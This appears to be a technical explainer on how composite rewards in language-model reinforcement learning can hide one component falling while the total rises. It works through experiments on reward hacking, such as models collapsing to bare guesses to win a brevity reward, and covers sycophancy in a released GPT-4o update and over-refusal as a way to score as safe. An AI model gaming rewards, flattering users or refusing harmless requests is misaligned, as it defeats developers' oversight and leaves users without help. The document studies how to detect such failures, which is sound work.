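# Detecting when a model trades one reward component for another

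## Composite rewards and what a total score hides

A composite reward is a single number that combines several separate scores, called component rewards, and developers use it to train language models. One component may rate whether an answer is correct, and another whether it is short. Training pushes the model towards responses with a high composite reward, but the composite can rise while one component falls, because a gain on another component makes up for the loss. Somebody who watches only the total will not notice. Plotting each component separately makes the fall visible, but interpreting the plots is harder. A rising component can be worthless, and a falling one can mean either that training has gone wrong or that the developers got the trade they wanted.

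### Training on a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then tune it. In the reinforcement-learning stage of tuning, the model receives a prompt and writes a response, a scorer gives the response a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The model in this role is the policy: a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The scorer may be a simple program that compares a final answer with the known one. It may also be a reward model, a second neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which response people would prefer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard objective, which for a prompt x and a response y amounts to

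$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy π. The second is a penalty, scaled by β, on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen earlier copy of the model. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not distinguish good changes from bad ones.

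Developers use several rewards mostly because no single score covers what they want from a response. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions behind the company's reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the final model. Separate rewards also let developers retrain or replace one component without touching the others, as Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, describe the common arrangement of a primary reward for the main task, such as correctness, plus auxiliary rewards for further properties such as brevity. Developers usually combine the rewards in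 a weighted sum, $R = \sum_i w_i r_i$, with weights that stay fixed throughout training.

Many experiments on composite rewards use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and the scorer gives each one a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

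$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

The result is the advantage of response i. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The advantage compares a response only with the others in its group, not with an absolute standard.

### Where the information goes

With a composite reward, the $r_i$ in that formula is the total. Suppose a group of four answers to a maths problem is scored with one point each for correctness, tidy format and brevity. A correct answer that is long and untidy totals 1. A wrong answer that is tidy and short totals 2, a wrong answer that is tidy but long totals 1, and an answer that fails on all three totals 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are 0, +1.41, 0 and −1.41. The only correct answer therefore gets no reinforcement, and a wrong one gets the most.

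Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, call the underlying problem profile aliasing. Under equal weights, a response that is only correct and a response that is only tidy have the same total, so the update treats them alike even if no reward component is faulty. They argue that the damage compounds because format and length are easier to learn than mathematics. Short, tidy answers come to fill the groups, leaving the algorithm few correct answers to reinforce.

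### Compensatory gaming

Compensatory gaming means raising the composite reward by gaining on one component while losing more on another than the designers would accept. The word "gaming" does not imply intent, because the behavior can arise just from the training algorithm making high-scoring responses more probable.

Suppose a developer trains a chat assistant on the average of two rewards, helpfulness and harmlessness, each scored from 0 to 1. Before training, the assistant averages 0.60 on helpfulness and 0.70 on harmlessness, for a total of 0.65. After training, it averages 0.40 on helpfulness and 0.98 on harmlessness, for a total of 0.69. A plot of the total would show a modest improvement but not the loss of a third of the helpfulness score.

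A policy could raise its safety score while becoming less helpful by declining more requests. Moskovitz and colleagues give safety and helpfulness as an example of reward models that can oppose each other, since a safety score may favour refusing some users. Lambert describes early chat models that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, apparently because of the word "kill". Declining a harmless request like this is called over-refusal, and the response is safe but useless to the user.

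The weights determine whether the trade raises the total score. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the total in the example changes by −0.20w + 0.28(1 − w), which is positive as long as w is below about 0.58. If the developer had put 0.6 on helpfulness, the same change in behaviour would have lowered the total. The weights therefore set how much of a gain in one component makes up for a loss in the other, even if nobody chose them with that in mind. In a plain weighted sum, this ratio never changes. With equal weights, for example, a gain of 0.1 in harmlessness makes up for a loss of 0.1 in helpfulness even when the model has little helpfulness left.

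### The score and the thing it scores

Helpfulness is an axis, meaning a quality of responses, and the component reward is only an attempt to measure it. The example has so far assumed that this measurement is accurate. To find out how helpfulness itself has changed, the developer needs an independent measure, meaning one that was not used as a reward in training, such as human ratings of new responses or a benchmark that the training reward does not include.

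Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a reward and its target can separate. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let one large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, play the part of the human judges and called it the gold model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its verdicts and then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as optimisation continued to raise the proxy score. For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with

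$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the penalty above). The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and beyond that point more training makes the policy worse by the gold standard. All of this happened with a single reward. There was no second component to trade against, so a rising component can be hollow even when nothing has paid for it.

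Composite rewards make it harder to find the point where raising a reward further starts to lower quality. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations, and scored it on two components: overlap in wording with a reference reply, and whether the reply had the same intent (to inform, to ask and so on). They used an average of other text-quality measures as a proxy for true quality. When they trained on either component alone, this average rose and then fell. When they fitted a surface to both components together, the average peaked at a different pair of values from those where the two separate curves had peaked. The experiment was small and used automatic metrics in place of human judges, so its numbers do not carry over to a modern assistant. However, testing each reward in isolation probably does not yield safe limits for the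 mixture there either.

The more blind spots a second reward model shares with the one used in training, the less useful it is as an independent check. Li and colleagues note that even ensembles of reward models share systematic errors.

### Four patterns

Putting component rewards next to independent measures gives four patterns worth telling apart.

| Pattern | Component rewards | Axes | Reading |
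|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Traded component | One falls while the total rises | An independent measure confirms the loss, where one exists | Compensatory gaming, if the loss goes beyond what the designers accept |
| 2. Gamed component | All rise | An independent measure of one axis falls | The policy is gaming the component reward for that axis |
| 3. Unmeasured loss | All may look healthy | Every measured axis holds, and an unmeasured one falls | No existing plot or test reveals it |
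| 4. Intended trade-off | One falls | The loss stays within a margin the designers chose in advance | Training did what the designers wanted |

Yuan and colleagues recorded a clear case of a model trading one reward component for others. In a mathematics run with equal weights on accuracy, format and length, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 (out of a possible 3) between training steps 35 and 40, while accuracy dropped from 0.258 to 0.090. A similar loss appeared in their benchmark tests, which suggests it was not just a quirk of the training data. After equal-weight training, one model's average accuracy on three sets of competition-style problems fell from 55.9 to 37.5 per cent, but the average of its accuracy, format and length scores rose from 46.0 to 75.4, so averaging the evaluation scores hid the loss just as combining the rewards had.

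Those plots would not reveal a gamed component, because every line on them goes up. Suppose the assistant learns to pad its answers with confident detail, and the helpfulness reward climbs to 0.75 while people who use the answers find them less useful than before. Only the people's ratings would show the problem. Gao and colleagues found this pattern in a setting with one component instead of several, where the gold score rose and then fell.

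The unmeasured loss is the worst of the four, and it has happened in a released product. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations and trials with a small number of users generally looked good. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, which was some evidence of a problem, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy and so had no score to weigh against the good results.

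### When a fall counts as gaming

An intended trade-off and an unintended one can produce identical curves. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model under a rule that gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. Compared with a run that rewarded correctness alone, its responses were 44 per cent shorter, and the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts was 0.581, down from 0.634. These results alone don't show whether the trade-off was acceptable. That depends on the minimum share a team set beforehand, so the same run would succeed with a floor of 0.55 and fail with a floor of 0.60.

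Li and colleagues also show in theory that whether a trade counts as reward hacking depends on how much the designers value each component. Their model has two main kinds of response, and in its simplest version no response can be both short and correct. One kind is always short, and the other aims for correctness and achieves it with probability ρ, where ρ is less than 1. If the composite weights the two rewards equally, training settles on the short responses, because they always earn their reward and the others only sometimes do. If the designers actually value correctness at $w_P$ and brevity at some smaller $w_A$, this outcome is reward hacking, meaning they would have preferred the other policy, exactly when $\rho\, w_P > w_A$. With values of 0.9 and 0.1, it is hacking if the success rate ρ is above about 11 per cent. With 0.6 and 0.4, ρ would have to exceed two thirds. Correctness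 collapses in both cases, and the training curves can't be used to distinguish them.

A component's score may also fall because the reward scored answers too highly at the start. If a helpfulness reward favours long answers, for example, adding a brevity reward will lower the helpfulness score as the padding disappears, though users may lose nothing. An independent measure of helpfulness can then show that the policy has not become less helpful.

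Whether a reward component has fallen also depends on the reference policy used for comparison, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. The 4-billion-parameter model of Li and colleagues solved 0.076 of the test problems before training and 0.220 after training on an equal mixture of correctness and brevity, so its accuracy nearly tripled. But training on correctness alone, with the same data and training budget, reached 0.634. Compared with that run, the mixture produced about two thirds lower accuracy, and its answers had shrunk to an average of nine tokens (words or fragments of words), little more than a bare guess. The run without the added reward is clearly the better reference for judging whether that reward damaged the main task, but it requires a second training run. Comparing with the starting model or the previous release avoids the extra run but can miss a loss of this kind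 entirely.

Reaching the verdict also requires a stated floor for each axis, the lowest level the designers will accept. Moskovitz and colleagues build thresholds into training. One of their methods keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each component reward to reach its own threshold, and it adjusts the weights on the components during training. Their thresholds mark the point past which more reward stops helping, rather than the least a designer would tolerate. But separate thresholds are still the right form for floors, because a surplus on one component cannot make up for a shortfall on another.

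Before training the invented assistant, the developers might write down a minimum helpfulness score of 0.50, as judged by human raters on a fixed set of prompts. If the starting model scores 0.60 and the trained one 0.42, the higher total reflects compensatory gaming. If they had set the minimum at 0.35, perhaps because the assistant was for young children and they were happy for it to refuse many requests, the same scores would reflect an intended trade-off. They have to set the minimum before seeing the results, because a team with a finished model and a rising total will be tempted to find almost any loss acceptable.

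## Training experiments that record each reward separately

Enforcing a minimum score on each axis requires a record of that score during training. The training code computes every component reward before adding them up, so saving the separate values takes almost no extra work. Four quantities are worth saving for each component: its mean, its spread within a group of responses, its correlation with the other components, and an independent measure of the same axis on prompts that training never uses. Several teams have published such records, and their curves are easy to misread.

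### What to log

Teams should record each reward component's mean before weighting, so that changing a weight does not by itself move the curve. The means multiplied by their weights add up to the mean total reward, so a team can calculate exactly how much each component contributed to any gain in the total.

Spread matters because GRPO only compares responses within a group. If all four answers in the earlier maths example had been tidy, the format reward would have added a point to each and left every advantage unchanged. A component therefore affects training only on prompts where the responses differ on it, and you can't tell from the mean how many such prompts there are. Suppose the policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest. Mean correctness is 0.5, and the standard deviation over the whole batch is also 0.5, but within every group it is zero. Correctness then contributes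 nothing to the update, which depends only on the rewards that do vary within groups. The useful figure is the standard deviation within each group, averaged over the groups.

Correlation, again within groups, shows whether two components conflict. If shorter answers tend to be wrong, brevity and correctness correlate negatively, and rewarding brevity more strongly will probably reduce correctness. With yes-or-no rewards, it is simpler to log the shares of responses that are correct and short, correct only, short only, or neither. The means and the correlation can both be calculated from these four shares. The shares also remain meaningful when one component has the same value for every response, which leaves the correlation undefined. This is not rare, because in a severe collapse one component reaches its maximum on every response.

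Scoring responses to held-out prompts with the training reward checks only whether the policy memorised answers, so it does not replace an independent measure.

### Why the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues define multi-reward hacking as a property of the combination of rewards, so every single reward in it may be sound. Write $J_f(\pi)$ for the average composite reward of a policy π when a rule f combines the components, and $J^*(\pi)$ for its average true reward, meaning what the designers actually value. The composite exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every policy $\pi_f$ that maximises $J_f$, some other policy π satisfies

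$$J_f(\pi_f) > J_f(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi_f) < J^*(\pi)$$

This means that the policy with the highest possible composite score is worse, by the designers' own standard, than some policy with a lower composite score. Both inequalities are strict, so a tie in the composite does not count. The definition applies to the optimum that training aims for, not to any particular checkpoint. It also depends on $J^*$, which no training log contains.

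To explain why training moves toward such an optimum, Li and colleagues reduce the problem to one prompt and three possible actions. A null action earns nothing. The other two actions each earn both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, the auxiliary-favouring action earns the auxiliary reward alone, while the primary-favouring action earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ and nothing the rest of the time. They call η the compatibility of the two rewards and ρ the primary success rate, which reflects how hard the main task is. The earlier example, where no response can be both short and correct, is the case η = 0.

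Take η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, and let the composite be the plain average of the two rewards, so that earning both is worth 1 and earning either one is worth 0.5. The expected composite rewards are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{auxiliary action:}\quad & 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.550 \\
\text{primary action:}\quad & 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0) = 0.505
\end{aligned}$$

The auxiliary action leads by 0.045. In general, the gap is $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ times the value of earning one reward instead of none, which here is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5. The whole gap comes from the 9 per cent of attempts in which the primary action aims at the hard target and misses, earning nothing when the easy action would have earned 0.5.

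In this example, the primary action gets the right answer 91 per cent of the time and the auxiliary action 10 per cent. If the designers value correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the true rewards are 0.83 for the primary action and 0.19 for the auxiliary action. Even so, a difference of 0.045 in the composite reward is enough to make training favour the auxiliary action. Each update makes the action with the higher composite reward a little more probable, so it makes up more of the next group and the next update favours it more strongly.

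Li and colleagues prove that under GRPO's average update, the probability of the auxiliary action approaches 1 as training continues indefinitely, whatever the starting probabilities. The proof covers any combination rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one of them, as long as η and ρ are both below 1. It applies to their small model and to the average update without sampling noise. In their calculation with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the auxiliary action took about a million updates to reach a probability of 99 per cent from one starting point. The result therefore shows which action the average update favours in the long run, but a real run may well end before that action's probability gets close to 1.

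In one calculation with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, Li and colleagues started the policy at 50 per cent null, 5 per cent auxiliary and 45 per cent primary. The primary action became more common at first and only later gave way to the auxiliary one. This happened because the average update to an action depends on its advantage multiplied by how often the policy chooses it. At the start, both useful actions beat the null action by a wide margin, and the policy chooses the primary one nine times as often, so the primary action gains the most. Once the null action has almost gone, the groups contain only the two useful actions, and the auxiliary action's small lead begins to affect the updates. The true reward rises and then falls along with the primary action. A developer who looked at the early part of these curves would see both components improving and would have no reason to stop training.

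### Correctness and brevity on Qwen models

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3 language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same kind of mixture. They trained for 500 steps on hard maths problems and capped responses at 512 tokens. The brevity reward gave one point to any response under 200 tokens. They again used a run trained on correctness alone as the reference. They tested the models on 1,498 held-out problems and reported accuracy per attempt and pass@4, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts.

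| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on | pass@4 | Accuracy per attempt | Share under 200 tokens | Correct and short | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 479 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.310 | 0.114 | 0.043 | 328 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.119 | 1.000 | 0.119 | 9 |
| Correctness, with brevity credit only for correct answers | 0.453 | 0.282 | 0.550 | 0.164 | 220 |

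With equal weights on correctness and brevity, the model stopped working through problems and wrote only an answer of about nine tokens. The two rewards averaged 0.56 on the held-out problems, against 0.21 for the run trained on correctness alone, so the collapsed run scored much higher on its own objective. In the logged curves, the brevity rate rose first, and then correctness fell.

The share of responses that were both correct and short was misleading, although it appears to measure exactly what the developer asked for. It reached 0.119 with the equal mixture, nearly three times the 0.043 of the reference run. Every response was short by then, so any guess that happened to be right counted as a joint success. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the share was 0.207 against 0.118. A developer who tracked only joint success would have concluded that the mixture was working. Plotting it next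 to overall correctness and length makes the problem much clearer, because a length of nine tokens leaves no room for any working.

Accuracy per attempt can also mislead. Over the collapsed run, it rose from 0.068 to 0.119, while pass@4 stayed at 0.138. The small gap between the two final values suggests that the collapsed model gave much the same guess on all four attempts. In the reference run, accuracy per attempt was 0.310 and pass@4 was 0.481.

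Li and colleagues score held-out problems with the same answer check they used in training, so these figures are not an independent measure. This matters less for maths answers than it would for helpfulness, though the check gives full credit for a lucky guess.

The collapse is harder to see in the correctness curve when the model has little accuracy to lose. When Li and colleagues repeated the brevity experiment with a small Llama model that started at about 6 per cent accuracy, the collapsed run ended at 0.172 and the correctness-only run at 0.201. They put the noise in held-out results at about ±0.02, so the correctness curve alone would have been only weak evidence of the collapse, but the median length of eight tokens made it clear.

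The timing also varied. They tested a deliberately flawed reward that gives a point to any negative answer, although only about 5 per cent of the true answers are negative. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the sum of this reward and correctness, and its accuracy stayed within about 2 per cent of the reference run's for most of training. It then fell to 0.044, against 0.708 for the reference, so normal accuracy halfway through training would not have shown how the run would end.

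Giving the flawed or easy reward less weight helped only sometimes. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the other reward, the 4-billion-parameter model did not shift to negative answers and scored 0.616 on pass@4, close to its reference of 0.634. The 1.7-billion-parameter model collapsed to 0.040 under the same weights, and both sizes collapsed under the brevity reward. GRPO's standardisation accounts for at least part of this. If all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong and only one is short, a brevity weight of w gives the short response a total of w and the others 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels w, so the short response gets an advantage of √7, about 2.65, whether w is 0.5 or 0.001. The weight therefore has no effect on problems that the policy never solves. Logging how many groups contain no correct response shows how often this happens.

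Accuracy did not always collapse completely. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the plain sum of correctness and a 128-token brevity reward, learned to reason within the limit and kept an accuracy somewhere between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.766 when trained on correctness alone. Some developers would accept that loss in exchange for much shorter answers. The auxiliary rewards in these experiments were all artificial, and most were so strict that the starting models rarely earned them.

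Training briefly on each reward alone can give a warning before the rewards are combined. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of a model for 300 steps on one reward each and measured how far each copy had moved, using the KL divergence from the starting model per generated token. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the copy trained on brevity had moved by 3.47 and the copy trained on correctness by 0.29. Across both Qwen models and four kinds of auxiliary reward, the copy trained on the auxiliary reward moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as the copy trained on correctness. A large movement suggests that the model can earn the reward through behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, such as a bare guess. The divergence captures this new behaviour when measured on text written by the trained copy, but mostly misses it when measured on text from the starting model. For brevity on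 the 4-billion-parameter model, the second measurement ranked the two rewards in the wrong order. A small movement does not establish that a reward measures what the designers care about.

### Normalising each reward separately

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) recorded a milder version of the same trade. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on competition maths for 500 steps, giving it one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under GRPO, the length reward rose nearly to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered, but began to decline again after roughly 400 steps.

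The problem was not visible in the length curve at that point, because the curve's mean stayed close to 1. Liu and colleagues had also logged the length of the longest response in each batch, which rose sharply after step 400. A mean can stay near its ceiling even when a few responses are extreme, so recording the largest and smallest raw values next to it is useful.

Their explanation is that GRPO loses information when it standardises the total. With two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, totals of 0 and 1 produce advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2, although in that case the better response has earned both rewards. Their method, GDPO, standardises each component within the group before adding:

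$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{ik} - \bar{r}_k}{s_k}$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is the reward of response i on component k, and $\bar{r}_k$ and $s_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on that component. GDPO then rescales the advantages over the whole batch. Before that rescaling, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and +1.41, double those for totals of 0 and 1.

Training with GDPO produced the same early drop in correctness, but the model recovered further and did not decline after step 400. On AIME, a benchmark of hard competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8 per cent before training, 23.1 after GRPO and 29.4 after GDPO. The share of its AIME answers over the length limit fell from 91.5 per cent to 10.8 under GRPO and 6.5 under GDPO. GDPO's separate normalisation did not always preserve accuracy this well. The accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell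 from 63.7 per cent to 54.6 with GRPO and 56.9 with GDPO, so most of the loss remained. These comparisons are with the starting models, not with models trained on correctness alone, so they don't show how much of the accuracy loss the length reward caused.

Li and colleagues tested a closely related method, MO-GRPO, which adds up the separately standardised rewards as GDPO does but omits the rescaling over the batch. In the brevity experiment, it left the two Qwen models with pass@4 scores of 0.151 and 0.217 and responses of nine tokens, about as bad as plain GRPO. The missing rescaling seems unlikely to explain this failure. It multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor, so it cannot change which response has the highest advantage, and the tasks differed much more than the algorithms did. Rescaling may still have some effect, because Liu and colleagues report that runs without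 it occasionally failed to converge.

| | Runs with MO-GRPO | Runs with GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters | DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 and 7 billion; Qwen3, 4 billion |
| Limit for the length reward | Under 200 tokens | At most 4,000 tokens |
| Longest response allowed in training | 512 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| Starting model's responses within the limit | 1 to 2 per cent | 65 to 89 per cent on the MATH benchmark, 9 to 29 per cent on AIME |
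| Starting accuracy per attempt | 5 to 7 per cent | 84 to 95 per cent on MATH, 30 to 64 per cent on AIME |

A model with 4,000 tokens can work through many competition problems and still collect the length reward. With 200 tokens and a hard problem, it often has to choose between solving the problem and collecting that reward. In the three-action model's terms, the GDPO runs probably had higher compatibility and a higher primary success rate, though neither team measured these directly.

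Li and colleagues' own calculations suggest that this could account for the disagreement. Their proof doesn't cover MO-GRPO, which can give different advantages to two responses with the same total, so they computed its average updates numerically, for groups of eight responses and a primary success rate of 0.9. At a compatibility of 0.1, GRPO and MO-GRPO both ended on the auxiliary action. At 0.2, from the same starting point, GRPO still ended there, but MO-GRPO stayed on the primary action. The threshold above which MO-GRPO stayed on the primary action was about 0.18, and it rose to 0.49 when the success rate dropped to 0.8. However, a policy that began with 20 per cent auxiliary and 50 per cent primary responses still ended on the auxiliary action under MO-GRPO at a compatibility of 0.2. Separate normalisation therefore probably helps where the main task is fairly reliable and the two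 rewards are compatible, but it offers little protection on hard problems with a tight limit.

Both teams had more success with a length reward that only correct answers can earn. Liu and colleagues found that halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. When they made the length reward conditional on correctness, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO scored 57.7 per cent on AIME, compared with 53.1 per cent under the unconditional reward, but 12.3 per cent of its answers exceeded the limit, compared with 0.2 per cent. A conditional reward is harder to interpret in the log because its curve falls when responses get longer or less accurate, so raw length needs its own curve.

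In another of their experiments, one reward component failed to improve. They trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. One variant of GRPO left out the division by the standard deviation. Over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this variant reached about the same correctness reward as GDPO, but none of its output in the final test had the required format, compared with 76 per cent for standard GRPO. Correctness had six times the range of format, so the total reward could rise through correctness alone.

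### An alarm based on spread

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) condenses many curves into a single number, which is less tedious than watching them by eye. The reward comes from a general preference model, a network that compares two responses along several learned dimensions (three in the main runs) and stays fixed during training. The dimensions have no meanings assigned in advance, but the team interprets them roughly as helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness.

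Each response gets a score on each dimension for how well it does against the rest of its group. One response's win is another's loss, so the group's average on every dimension is always zero, and there is no curve of means to plot. Umer and colleagues track the spread instead. For each dimension they compute its share of the total variance between responses, $\alpha_l$, and compare the shares at step t with those at the start:

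$$D(t) = \sum_{l} \alpha_l^{(t)} \log \frac{\alpha_l^{(t)}}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}$$

D is again a KL divergence, applied here to variance shares rather than the policy's probabilities. If three dimensions start with equal shares and one grows to 60 per cent while the others shrink to 20 each, D is about 0.15. At 70, 15 and 15 per cent, it is about 0.28. When D exceeds 0.20, a controller lowers the weight of the dimensions whose share has grown, raises the weight of the others, and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

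They tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct for five epochs (passes through the training prompts), with and without the controller. As an outside measure, they used the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard set of prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. With an 8-billion-parameter preference model and no controller, the win rate peaked at 55.9 per cent after two epochs, then fell to 52.8 after three and 47.8 after five. With the controller, it was 56.5 per cent after both three and five epochs.

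The controller looks useful as a correction, at least in this one setup, but D is less convincing as an alarm. By the end of the third epoch the win rate had fallen by three points, yet D was only 0.11, well below the trigger of 0.20. With a smaller preference model, D was 0.18 after a drop of 1.5 points. D may have briefly crossed 0.20 earlier in the run, which end-of-run figures would not show. Lowering the trigger is not an easy fix, because at 0.05 the controller also interfered with useful learning, and the win rate after three epochs was 52.4, slightly worse than with no controller.

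A more fundamental problem with relying on spread is that variance on a dimension shrinks whether responses become equally good or equally bad on it. The brevity experiment on Qwen3-1.7B shows how this could mislead. Going by the held-out rates, correctness accounted for about 73 per cent of the combined variance of the two rewards before training. After the collapse, every response was short, so brevity had no variance left and correctness accounted for practically all of it. D would then be about 0.31, above the trigger, and the controller would take weight away from correctness, the component that had collapsed. Midway through the shift to short responses, when short and long ones were mixed together, the same monitor would have correctly flagged brevity. These rates pool all the prompts, so the variances within groups would differ somewhat. Where a component has a meaningful mean, plotting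 it next to the spread removes the ambiguity.

### Finding where a component stops helping

The trigger of 0.20 was a setting that worked well in tests. Moskovitz and colleagues had earlier derived a threshold for each component from an independent evaluation of text quality, which rose and then fell in their GPT-2 experiment. They plotted quality against the component's value instead of against the training step, and set the threshold at the value where quality peaked.

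For the two components together, the thresholds came from the peak of the fitted surface. That peak was in a different place from the peaks for each component alone, so a team that changes the mixture will probably have to repeat the process. The method also requires deliberately training past the peak, because a peak can't be recognised before the model has passed it, and taking the independent measure at many checkpoints.

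Li and colleagues also tested a constrained method adapted from Moskovitz and colleagues, and it collapsed like most of the others they compared. Their version sets a minimum brevity rate of 0.5 and adjusts the weight on brevity until the policy reaches it. Once the rate passed 0.5, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and the run continued on correctness alone. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it still ended with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.140. A plausible reason is that a policy that almost always writes the same guess gives GRPO hardly any differences in correctness to reinforce. On two Llama models under the brevity reward, the same method kept accuracy above 0.6. These results don't test the thresholds of Moskovitz and colleagues, because the adapted version's minimum for brevity wasn't based on a peak found by independent evaluation, and it had no minimum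 for correctness.

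## Tracing a gain in the total score to its components

For a weighted sum with fixed weights, the separate curves in a log are enough to divide a gain in the total among the components:

$$\Delta R = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta r_i$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the change in the average composite reward, and $\Delta r_i$ is the change in the average of component i. Each term $w_i\,\Delta r_i$ is one component's contribution.

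### Splitting a weighted sum

For example, Li and colleagues used a flawed reward that gave a point for any negative answer. The table compares two versions of Qwen3-1.7B on the held-out problems, one trained on correctness alone and the other on the average of correctness and the flawed reward.

| | Correctness | Negative answers | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correctness only | 0.310 | 0.036 | 0.173 |
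| Trained on both, equal weights | 0.021 | 0.999 | 0.510 |
| Change | −0.289 | +0.963 | +0.337 |
| Contribution (change × 0.5) | −0.145 | +0.482 | +0.337 |

The total score nearly tripled. The flawed reward added 0.482 points, and the loss of correctness subtracted 0.145. Such contributions are better reported in reward points than as percentages of the net gain, because the percentages grow without limit as the gains and losses come closer to cancelling out. Here they would be 143% and −43%.

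These figures compare two trained policies. Both runs started from the same model and used the same data and training budget, so the difference reflects the added reward, apart from some noise. The same formula works between two checkpoints of a single run. In the run by Yuan and colleagues where accuracy fell between steps 35 and 40, the total rose by 0.528 over those steps. Accuracy contributed −0.168, so format and length together contributed +0.696. Contributions from successive intervals add up to the contribution over the whole run, so a team can find when the trade took place.

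A component's contribution also depends on the reference policy. When Li and colleagues added the brevity reward on the same model, correctness contributed about −0.10 relative to the correctness-only run but about +0.03 relative to the starting model.

A training total often includes more than the named rewards. If it includes the KL penalty, the penalty needs its own term, or the contributions will not add up to the change in the total. If the reward weights change during training, part of the change in the total comes from the weights themselves.

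Even an exact split doesn't explain why the policy changed. Correctness would make the same negative contribution if the answer checker had developed a bug or an excessive learning rate had damaged the model. The split also can't show whether the change was unwanted, since a loss of 0.145 reward points may be within the margin the designers chose or far outside it. Finding the cause requires comparisons that hold something fixed or change one reward at a time.

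### Rewards that multiply

Some composite rewards multiply their components. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, multiplied a response's length by the proportion of distinct three-word sequences in it and by its relevance to the question. They found this worked better than adding the three. When components are multiplied, one factor near zero brings the whole reward close to zero, so neglecting any factor greatly lowers the reward.

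However, a change in a product can't be split uniquely among its factors. Suppose a response scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, and after more training the response to the same prompt scores 0.5 and 0.9. The product rises from 0.32 to 0.45, a gain of 0.13. One can attribute this gain by changing the factors one at a time, but the amount attributed to each factor depends on which changes first.

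| Order | Contribution of helpfulness | Contribution of harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness changes first | −0.3 × 0.4 = −0.12 | 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 | +0.13 |
| Harmlessness changes first | −0.3 × 0.9 = −0.27 | 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.40 | +0.13 |
| Average of both orders | −0.195 | +0.325 | +0.13 |

Neither order is more correct, since both scores changed together. The average in the last row is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. It averages each player's contribution over every possible order. This treats all the factors alike, and the parts add up to the total, but the figure of −0.195 still depends on the convention chosen. The sign is more dependable than the size because, as long as the scores are positive, a factor that fell makes a negative contribution in every order.

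Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and removes the dependence on order. The contributions become −0.47 and +0.81, which add up to the 0.34 change in the logarithm of the reward. The method fails if any factor is zero, which is common with yes-or-no rewards.

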